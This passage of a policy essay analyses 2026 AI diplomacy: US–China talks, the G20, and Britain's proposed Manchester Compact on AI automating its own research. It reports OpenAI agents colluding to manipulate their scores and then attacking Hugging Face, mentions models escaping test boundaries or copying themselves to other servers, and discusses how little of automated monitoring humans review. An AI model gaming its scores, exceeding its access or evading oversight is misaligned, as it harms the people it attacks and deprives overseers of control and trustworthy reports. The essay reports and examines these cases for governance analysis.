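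An agreement's value to America also depends on whether China keeps to it. If America complies and China secretly races with probability *c*, America loses *c*(10 + *h*) on average, compared with 2*h* in an open race. The agreement is therefore better for America if *c* is below 2*h*/(10 + *h*). If America expects to win the open race and values winning at 5, this limit drops to (2*h* − 5)/(10 + *h*).

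| Expected harm from each country that races (*h*) | Highest tolerable chance of cheating, if the race is even | Highest tolerable chance of cheating, if America expects to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | None; racing is better anyway |
| 3 | 46% | 8% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% |

A government that thinks the danger is small and its own lead secure has little reason to want an agreement, even one with excellent inspectors. This is roughly the Trump administration's position, and it depends much more on those two beliefs than on sovereignty. The game leaves out the possibility that a careful leader would cause less harm than a careless one, a point that supporters of the race would insist on.

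### From "hoax" to "guardrails" and back

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. About two weeks later, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which they would in effect police themselves. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies.

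On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. The task force's stated purposes are, first, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and, second, to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the group has 120 days to set out AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government is responsible for. Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, about seven weeks after the G20 summit in Miami.

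In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

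Trump may not have said "robust". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) attributes that wording to reports from the White House press pool. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, wrote for the Associated Press that he had vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) also reported that he opposed "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing robust regulation means rejecting strong rules anywhere, including American ones that a president opposed only to globalist regulation might accept. "Globalist" seems more likely, because Trump uses the word often and it fits better with what he had said about guardrails two weeks earlier.

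On that reading, he was more consistent that autumn than the headlines suggest. He came to accept that AI has dangers and to tolerate some domestic safeguards, as long as they didn't make America lose its lead, but he never accepted that foreigners should help write them. The shift was also mostly in tone. The accord is voluntary, the task force has not yet reported, and IANS notes that the excerpts of the Shenzhen speech mentioned no new order, bill or rule.

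Trump also calls all AI "super intelligence", or "SI", a term that researchers reserve for systems far more capable than people. The label makes ordinary products such as office chatbots sound more significant than they are. It also makes it harder to warn people about actual superintelligence, because the government now uses the same word for technology it is promoting.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

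In December the administration faced a frontier risk that was hard to call a hoax. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

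Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement announced no pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

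If the report is right, this is closer to securitisation than anything in Kyle's Munich speech, because an intelligence agency asked private researchers to stop their work on security grounds. But the agency did not order them to stop, and people who find software flaws routinely warn those who can fix them before telling the public, so some of the secrecy was ordinary good practice.

The episode suggests that the US government will accept a frontier risk as real and urgent once it looks like a national security problem. It is weaker evidence that the US refuses to cooperate, since American officials briefed their British counterparts, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the briefing was a favour to an ally, which no international rule required. Weak cryptography is a very clear example of a cross-border danger, because countries everywhere rely on the same internet protocols.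 Yet the Kenyan or Brazilian government will learn the details only when the US government and two companies decide to share them. Such governments also have some reason to be suspicious, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies had just found such weaknesses separately, which supports her point, and a third company to find them could be Chinese.

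### What Trump and Xi have agreed

While rejecting global governance, Trump has negotiated about AI with the country he most wants to beat.

| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on guardrails | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | A pledge of more cooperation and, by the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | How either side could check |
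| Miami, December | Still to come | |

In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*, Stan (2026) was sceptical about the September meeting because of the outcome in May. The September meeting went somewhat better. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But both governments confirmed the incident channel and faster work on crisis communication between their militaries (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

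The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would cover risks as well as benefits and hold its next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness will depend on these details, because an AI incident may be harder to recognise than a missile launch. For example, a model that has copied itself onto a stranger's server may look like an ordinary computer fault for days.

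After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary, as described in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), is vaguer, with a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug controls.

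Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which explains why it was possible. Neither government wants its own weapons to start a war without permission, so each has a reason to keep the agreement even if the other breaks it. But a country that kept to a limit on training larger models could fall behind if the other did not. So far, the two leaders have agreed only to measures that put neither country at a disadvantage in the AI race. These measures still matter, especially because the Bletchley Declaration and the UN's panel and Dialogue all leave out military AI.

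Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, with a new licensing rule for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The two countries would probably struggle to share much technical information about incidents while one describes the other's models this way.

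### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, which the United States will host on 14 and 15 December. The venue is Trump National Doral, a resort that the president's family owns.

The United States, as host, has cut down the G20 agenda. Two delegates told the South China Morning Post that at a drafting session in late June the United States had pressed the others to remove language on poverty reduction, the shift to cleaner energy, and gender. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the Americans wanted to concentrate on immigration, cross-border crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One delegate said they regarded the gathering as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". Both delegates spoke anonymously and were plainly annoyed, and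 negotiators could still change the text they described.

AI is not on that list, but it falls under the themes that the State Department announced in December 2025 for the American G20 presidency: cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technologies. Under those themes, AI is a source of growth and rules are one of the things holding it back. Local experts consulted for *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) still thought AI might be a major topic.

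In 2019 the G20's members, including the United States under the first Trump administration, endorsed non-binding principles for "human-centred" AI, which include robustness, security and safety. A short text repeating those principles would be consistent with most of what the US government says now. An agreement on common tests for frontier models would be a surprise, and anything new on AI risk in Miami seems more likely to come from Trump's meeting with Xi than from the G20 as a whole.

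### Would an American lead keep anyone safe?

The best case for the American position holds even if AI is dangerous. Dangerous abilities appear first in the leading laboratories. If those laboratories are American, a government that answers to voters learns of the danger early and can prepare, as it did with weaknesses in cryptography. If joint rules slowed those laboratories and nobody could verify that China was obeying them, a less open government might find the next such weakness and keep it secret. A UN process with 193 members would also take years, and its rules would probably describe models that no longer mattered. Washington could still make narrow deals with Beijing when both sides benefit.

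This is a serious argument, and the part about verification is the hardest to answer. But a lead protects a country against its rivals' models much better than against its own. If a frontier model escapes its developers' control, it hardly helps that the developers are American, and some of the models documented crossing the boundaries of their tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lead also only gives a country time. Treating AI as a race gives the leader a reason to use that time to get further ahead instead of working on safeguards, and when other countries catch up, everyone depends on whatever defences and agreements exist by then.

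The reply is more convincing about loss of control than about misuse, where finding a flaw first helps the defender. It is also a better argument for limited agreements that each side can verify than for a global regulator, which the United States would refuse to join. The incident channel would be a reasonable start. A shared list of what the two governments must report, and how soon, would not slow any American laboratory or give the UN any authority, and it would show whether Beijing keeps a small commitment.

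## Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 2026

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to get an international agreement on frontier AI, which he calls the Manchester Compact. Its core principle would be that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His main reason for hurrying is that AI companies are handing more and more of their own research to AI.

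### How the plan developed

Burnham took office in the week of 20 July 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the G20 would work on AI safety standards under Britain's presidency, CINA Radio reported in *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He also thought governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026).

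Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was offering Britain as an honest broker. Britain's testing institute gives it some claim to the role. But it is a close American ally, and its decisions on the Paris and New Delhi declarations both matched Washington's, so China has reason to doubt its neutrality.

Other people were already pressing governments about recursive self-improvement. By 28 September, a group of heads of state had issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute's policy director responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026).

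Burnham took up the subject himself in late November. On Saturday the 28th he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, is dated the next day and comes from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI). On Monday the 30th Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and had the letter published that afternoon.

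The G20 plan was two months old when the letter arrived from an institute that is part of Burnham's own government. The letter gave him a more urgent reason for a policy he had already chosen. The warning may still be right, but other governments will want to see the evidence behind it.

### What the institute warned about

The AI Security Institute published a background paper, *Technical primer*, with the letter. The primer describes a feedback loop that the UN panel had also noted, in which AI speeds up AI research. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which the process needs no human intervention. The institute worries that research could speed up until nobody has time to measure what new models can do, assess the risks, or develop and test safeguards.

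This is a reason for alarm only if AI is doing a large and growing share of AI research, developers lack a method that makes a model consistently act as intended, and there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will still work on stronger systems.

The evidence for the first is striking, though most of it comes from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives these figures:

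| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent work that an average researcher directs per working day | Half an eight-hour day | Almost six eight-hour days |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI leads, with people only supervising | Under 1% (February) | 26% |

OpenAI's figure measures how much work agents do, not how much useful research they produce. According to the same account, agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help and need people to step in on the rest.

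Anthropic's 26 percent would not speed up research very much by itself. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 percent as long as before, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over 90 percent of the work. The last stretch of automation matters so much because people limit the speed of the whole as long as they do a fixed part of the work. Even with full automation, experiments would need time and computing power.

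AI also speeds up the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, described METR's findings in a letter to a parliamentary committee. METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's use in research explained a majority of the acceleration. ai-monitor slightly overstates this estimate when it reports that models are improving about twice as fast because of AI's help.

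If the rate rises from 1 to 2 and AI's help accounts for most of the increase, that help alone would raise the rate above 1.5. That is still a big effect, but it concerns one company and tasks where success is easy to define.

An incident at OpenAI in July illustrates the UN panel's worry about agents that ignore instructions. According to ai-monitor, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

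The third point is the hardest to settle, because nobody can test a safety technique on a model that does not exist yet. The institute's evaluations of current models also raised doubts about whether tests reflect real behaviour and whether one AI can reliably supervise another. People can't easily take over that supervision, because there is too much to read. According to ai-monitor, around 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people look at only about 50 of every 100,000 records that an automated monitor flags.

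How bad that is depends on how Anthropic picks the 50 records. Suppose one flagged record in a thousand shows a serious breach. If people chose 50 at random, the chance of finding any would be about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If software ranked the records well and people read the worst ones, they might find most of the serious breaches. But the review would then depend on the software, and supervision by software is what is in doubt.

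The three problems also make one another worse. The institute points out that the more research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor and also make that successor harder to check. This risk is still mostly hypothetical, since the public evidence covers faster research and misbehaving agents but not flaws inherited in this way.

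### From "uncertain" to "tipping point"

The institute was openly unsure how far the automation of research would go. Burnham sounded much surer when he spoke for himself, but he acknowledged the institute's doubt to MPs. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that he told them the institute believed, but was not certain, that capabilities could outrun oversight.

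| Where the wording comes from | How certain it is |
|---|---|
| The institute's background paper | How far and how fast automation will go "is uncertain", and progress "could slow down as well as speed up" |
| The institute's view, as Burnham gave it to MPs | AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" |
| Downing Street's summary | "it looks like we could be approaching a moment" when AI development needs few or no people |
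| Burnham's quotation in the same press release | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| Burnham to MPs | "We're at the tipping point" |

The press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains both of the middle versions of the warning, so the warning becomes stronger within a single page. The release doesn't mention that progress might slow, and it leaves out the company figures, which would have shown readers why the institute was worried.

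Burnham also changed the meaning of recursive self-improvement. The institute defines it as research that needs no human intervention, while Burnham described systems that could "build themselves without human control". An automatic train can run without a driver while people in a control room remain able to stop it, and an AI developer might keep that kind of control over automated research. People can also take part at every stage without understanding what they are approving. Burnham's definition includes loss of control, although the second and third points above are meant to establish whether automation leads to it.

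The prime minister's approach is partly defensible. A leader who waited for certainty would never act on a risk like this one, and MPs will not change a government's priorities because of a heavily qualified warning. But he could have said that even a modest chance of losing control of AI justified an agreement. That argument is stronger than the one he made because it would still hold if AI progress slowed for a year. Sunak made roughly the same argument in 2023.

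### The four guardrails

The government has published a sentence or so on each of the proposed Compact's four guardrails, so it is not yet fully clear what they would require. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 December.

The first is human control, which means that AI should do "what we want" and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to monitor their AI agents, limit what the agents can access, and keep a working way to stop them. Developers might also have to slow their research if people could no longer follow it. Governments would have to decide how much control is enough, and someone would have to check whether developers meet that standard.

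Developers cannot honestly promise the first half of this if they have no method for making a model consistently do what they intend. The second half, noticing a problem and intervening, is easier to achieve and to test. An inspector could plant a misbehaving agent in a company's system and time how long people take to find it and shut it down.

The sentence also doesn't define "we", and a developer, its customers and its government can want different things from the same model. Chinese officials may mean political control when they ask for "controllable" AI, so Britain and China could both endorse the sentence but mean different things by it.

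Under the second guardrail, openness, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. Governments would need an office that can receive the reports, protect trade secrets and warn other countries. Britain has not defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more specific and would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

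If the duty applied only once a model was released, it would not cover the internal models that companies use for research. According to ai-monitor, the institute warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any state tester or member of the public gets access, and may never release some of them.

A prompt-reporting rule, however short its deadline, also cannot make a company report an incident it does not know about. OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because it was unaware of it. Prompt reporting, the second guardrail, therefore depends on the first.

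Under the third, independent experts could check that developers are managing the risks. Companies would have to give those experts enough access, probably to unreleased models and internal records as well. The government does not define who counts as independent, who would choose and pay the experts, or what would happen to a company that failed the check. The United States also seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI. Each country might use its own inspectors and a shared method, but then other countries would have to trust the results.

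The last guardrail is that the public can be confident AI is "a force for good", built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors. Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals suggests work that companies can do, such as checking customers' identities and blocking certain requests. The other aim, building AI for science and medicine, is a hope about what companies will choose to sell, and almost any government could claim to be meeting it.

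The vagueness may be useful. After New Delhi and Geneva, a text about danger alone would have little appeal to countries that mainly want access to AI, and this guardrail gives them a reason to join. But widening access can conflict with reducing danger, because openly released models help criminals as well as hospitals that can't afford a commercial service.

The government has not said what legal form the Compact would take. "Compact" could mean a treaty with inspections or another declaration that creates no duties. A declaration is much more likely because the deadline is a summit.

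### Recursive self-improvement as a diplomatic argument

Recursive self-improvement gives Burnham a better argument for international rules than most of the dangers governments have cited since 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wanted each country to regulate the models that people there can use, but such rules cannot cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Only the laboratory's home government can regulate that model, so every other country has to persuade that government to act.

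The argument also does not depend on treating a rival as the threat. If a developer lost control of its research, the harm would spread to friendly and hostile countries alike, and the developer's own country might suffer first. That makes the subject easier for Washington and Beijing to discuss than stolen secrets or export controls. In July, Xi had already spoken of preventing loss of control.

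However, the same argument gives governments another reason to race, because the first country to automate the whole process may gain a growing lead over the others, as ai-monitor points out. Burnham has not explained how the Compact would stop members from cheating to get that lead.

That would require a way for each country to verify what the others are doing. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification. Britain could contribute a lot because AISI already has people who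 do related work.

Governments have to agree on what they are limiting before anyone can verify the limit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Programmers have used software to write software for decades. If an AI agent runs experiments overnight and a researcher approves the results in the morning, it isn't obvious which side of Burnham's "line in the sand" that falls on. It would probably depend on whether the researcher understood the results before approving them.

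In the same week as Burnham's hearing, White writes, Amodei set out five principles that he thinks laws on AI safety should follow. One of them is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, so that people stay involved. A speed limit would restrict Anthropic more than most companies, because it is among those moving fastest, though a leading company also has an interest in rules that stop others from overtaking it. The limit would go further than the four guardrails, which do not set a pace for research or give anyone the power to stop it.

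### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Burnham also told MPs about a cyberattack that had badly disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. The government had taken some services offline in the week before the hearing. The Associated Press quotes him as saying the attack was "enabled using AI tools", but the press release says only that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that attackers had used AI.

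The attack made an abstract subject concrete, because few voters have an opinion on automated research but millions of people depend on the DWP for their income. The attack also let Burnham present AI safety as protection for ordinary people, which answered a complaint campaigners had made about Bletchley.

The incident is weak evidence for the Compact, though. If criminals or a foreign state used AI to attack a government department, that is misuse, in which the AI did what its users wanted, and does not show that AI is close to building itself or escaping control. Nor does the incident yet show that the danger crossed a border, because the authorities have not established who was responsible. It mainly supports the part of the fourth guardrail about bad actors, along with spending on better defences at home.

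The government's practical response is mostly domestic. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, a review of lessons from the attack on the DWP and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules for services such as energy and water and extend them to data centres, but it does not cover government services. Ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to bodies like the DWP.

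### Should a British law come first?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, the government has not passed such a law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Twycross gave the Lords much the same answer in July 2025.

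The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the manifesto promise is more justified now than in 2024, when it relied heavily on abilities that AI might one day have. The chancellor has since told banks to prepare for a major security event because of the thousands of security flaws that Mythos found.

"At the model level" means placing duties on the companies that build models, rather than leaving each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the case for this. A medical regulator can examine an AI tool that reads scans, and a financial regulator can examine one that approves loans, but neither has any reason to look at agents doing research inside an AI company. Without a law aimed at developers, no regulator is responsible for overseeing those agents.

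Seeking an international agreement before passing a British law has some logic. Most of the leading developers are American, and a British law might lead them to delay releases in Britain without changing how they do research in California. An international standard would also save companies from complying with several conflicting ones.

But these points support a modest law more than no law. Britain could require companies that sell frontier models there to report incidents and submit to testing, then revise those duties once the G20 reached an agreement. Without a law, Britain will have neither domestic rules nor an agreement if the talks fail. A law would also help Burnham's diplomacy, because he is asking other governments to accept openness and independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory itself.

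### Testing that depends on permission

No law requires companies to give AISI access to their models, so it relies on their cooperation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it criticises a developer too harshly, it could have more trouble getting access to that developer's next model.

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". Whatever Anthropic's reason was, an inspection system that lets companies refuse inspection is a poor basis for the third guardrail.

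Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had raised the same problem after the Hugging Face attack. In a letter of 4 September, published on the UK Parliament website, she asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal duties. She also asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents, and how confident ministers were in the companies' pre-release safety tests.

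A dispute over METR's report then showed how limited Parliament's access to information is. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on how AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data but redacted parts of the published version. White refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

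Anthropic's reason for withholding the material is stronger than most companies' reasons for commercial secrecy, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But it justifies withholding the material only from the public, and Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

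The redacted figure is among the most important evidence for Burnham's tipping point. MPs currently have to take METR's word for it, and METR had to rely on access that Anthropic chose to give. Anthropic has been more open than it had to be, and a company that commissioned no such study would have had nothing to redact. A legal duty to report would apply equally to Anthropic and to such a company.

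So far, Burnham has relied on persuasion. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He is also making AISI's expertise available to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers but would not give AISI any new power to demand models from companies.

### Washington and the calendar

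The biggest obstacle to the Compact is the lack of American support. The G20 works by consensus, so any one member can block or weaken a text. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. He has since become more open to guardrails, but not to letting other countries help set them. Britain's natural partner in Washington is AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

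Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable among the proposal's difficulties. A coalition of the willing could agree on stricter standards than the whole G20, and its members could use their markets to encourage companies to comply. Without the United States, however, it would leave out most of the world's frontier research.

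The G20 suits Burnham's argument better than a summit open to everyone, because it includes the two countries that matter most for automated research and is small enough to negotiate a detailed text. But most African and Asian countries would have no seat of their own, and would again be asked to trust rules that others had written.

Burnham hopes leaders will sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027. By then, at the rates the UN panel cited, AI agents could handle software tasks three to eight times as long as those they can handle now. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the world is already at the tipping point. If it is, an agreement in a year's time may be too late, and he should be asking for emergency measures now. If a year is soon enough, the institute's more cautious wording was more accurate.

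AISI's standards could partly make up for the delay, because companies can adopt a testing method before leaders endorse it. Burnham has also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Well before November, Britain could define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one and write a rule about internal models, which would show other governments what it is asking them to accept.

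## What the cases share, where they differ and what framing changed

Britain argued for international action on frontier AI in 2023 and again in 2026, but in between it endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that barely alludes to danger. Other governments have changed their positions about as much. The table compares the seven cases, with Bletchley and Seoul in separate rows because different governments signed each one.

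| Case | Problem named | Cause | Strongest word for the harm | Claim about time | Remedy | Who joined or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Capabilities "not fully understood" | "Catastrophic" | Understanding is "especially urgent" | Shared science, national policies | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Models that help make weapons or evade oversight | "Unprecedented advancements" | "Severe" | Company frameworks due before Paris | Thresholds, a network of institutes | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers), 16 companies; not China |
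| Paris, 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets | A few dominant companies | None | "Urgency to narrow the inequalities" | Public-interest platform, observatories | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; the US and UK refused |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Unequal access | None blamed | None | AI is at "an inflection point" | Voluntary sharing of tools and know-how | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China |
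| United Nations, 2025–2026 | Capabilities outrunning tests; concentrated power | Weak tests, reliance on developers' goodwill | "Catastrophic" | "Do not wait" | Shared evidence, common baselines, a global fund | 163 countries at the Dialogue; the US and Paraguay voted against the panel's members |
| China, 2023–2026 | Loss of control, misuse, an AI divide | Speed, and other states' barriers | "Loss of control" | A framework "at an early date" | WAICO, training, open technology | 38 founding members of WAICO; not the US |
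| United States since 2025 | Losing the lead in AI | Rules at home, China abroad | National security risks | America must win a race | Fewer rules, exports, an incident channel with China | Refused Paris, endorsed New Delhi |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | AI research without human control | Companies automating their own research | "Dangerous" | "We're at the tipping point" | Human control, openness, independent checks, beneficial use | Nobody yet; Britain wants signatures in November 2027 |

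### What recurs and what divides

Every row contains a claim about speed or timing, so speed alone can't explain why governments want different things. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, Britain's AI minister wrote that the pace of progress "demands an up-to-date, shared understanding" of capabilities. The minister expected that understanding to build trust and help people adopt AI. At Bletchley, Britain had wanted much the same understanding in order to prevent catastrophe.

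Governments cite uncertainty almost as often, and call for shared evidence to address it. Shared evidence is the easiest remedy to agree on because it commits nobody to a rule. The Trump administration is the main exception. It calls frontier systems "poorly understood" and wants to test them, but it voted against the UN's panel of scientists.

The governments disagree most about causes. The two texts that both the United States and China endorsed, from Bletchley and New Delhi, assign no blame. When China blames "exclusive groups" or the United States blames foreign regulators, the other side has an obvious reason not to sign. The severity of the language seems to matter much less, since both countries endorsed the Bletchley text, which includes the word "catastrophic", and the New Delhi text, which has no word for harm.

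### What the word counts show

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a personal website, counts keywords in the summits' outcome documents. "Safety" or "safe" appears 82 times for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and 0 for New Delhi. Over the same four summits, "risk" falls from 57 to 26 to 1 to 0. References to frontier models fall from 44 for Bletchley to 15 for Seoul, and there are none for Paris or New Delhi.

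The direction is right, but the numbers are rough. They aren't adjusted for length, and 82 is far too many for the short Bletchley Declaration, so the count probably includes other summit papers. No form of "open" was counted in the New Delhi text, even though that text is praised on the same page for its "explicit embrace of open AI resources".

Word counts can also mislead about substance. Leaders in Seoul listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as headline goals, but Brookings found that they said little about next steps on the first two. The specific commitments were still about safety.

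The trend extends beyond the summits. Lawfare compared statements by G7 leaders and found that by 2025 they had considerably narrowed their earlier emphasis on global risks. The leaders expressed concern about power grids and about people being excluded from the technology, but no longer mentioned deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats. That same year, as evidence of the danger grew, three leading developers added safeguards against biological misuse.

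### Did words move states, or did states choose the words?

One explanation is that alarming descriptions of AI persuaded governments to act and reassuring ones let them relax. The alternative is that diplomacy shaped the framing, with hosts choosing words that suited their own interests and would get the great powers to sign.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If governments respond to how a risk is described, one that has accepted a danger should keep acting on it after an election, and similar texts should attract similar signatories. If their interests determine their position, the wording should change with the host or the administration, regardless of the evidence.

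The closest thing to a natural experiment came in December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, when ministers from 29 nations in the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024) notes that their declaration still put "safe" first among the qualities AI should have, but was more favourable to innovation than Bletchley's and implied that some compromise on safety might be necessary. The technology had hardly changed in that time, but the host was now India instead of Britain, and India had endorsed the Bletchley text. The comparison is imperfect because China does not belong to the partnership and the partnership's remit is wider than frontier risk. Still, it suggests that India's development framing in 2026 was not a late reaction against Bletchley.

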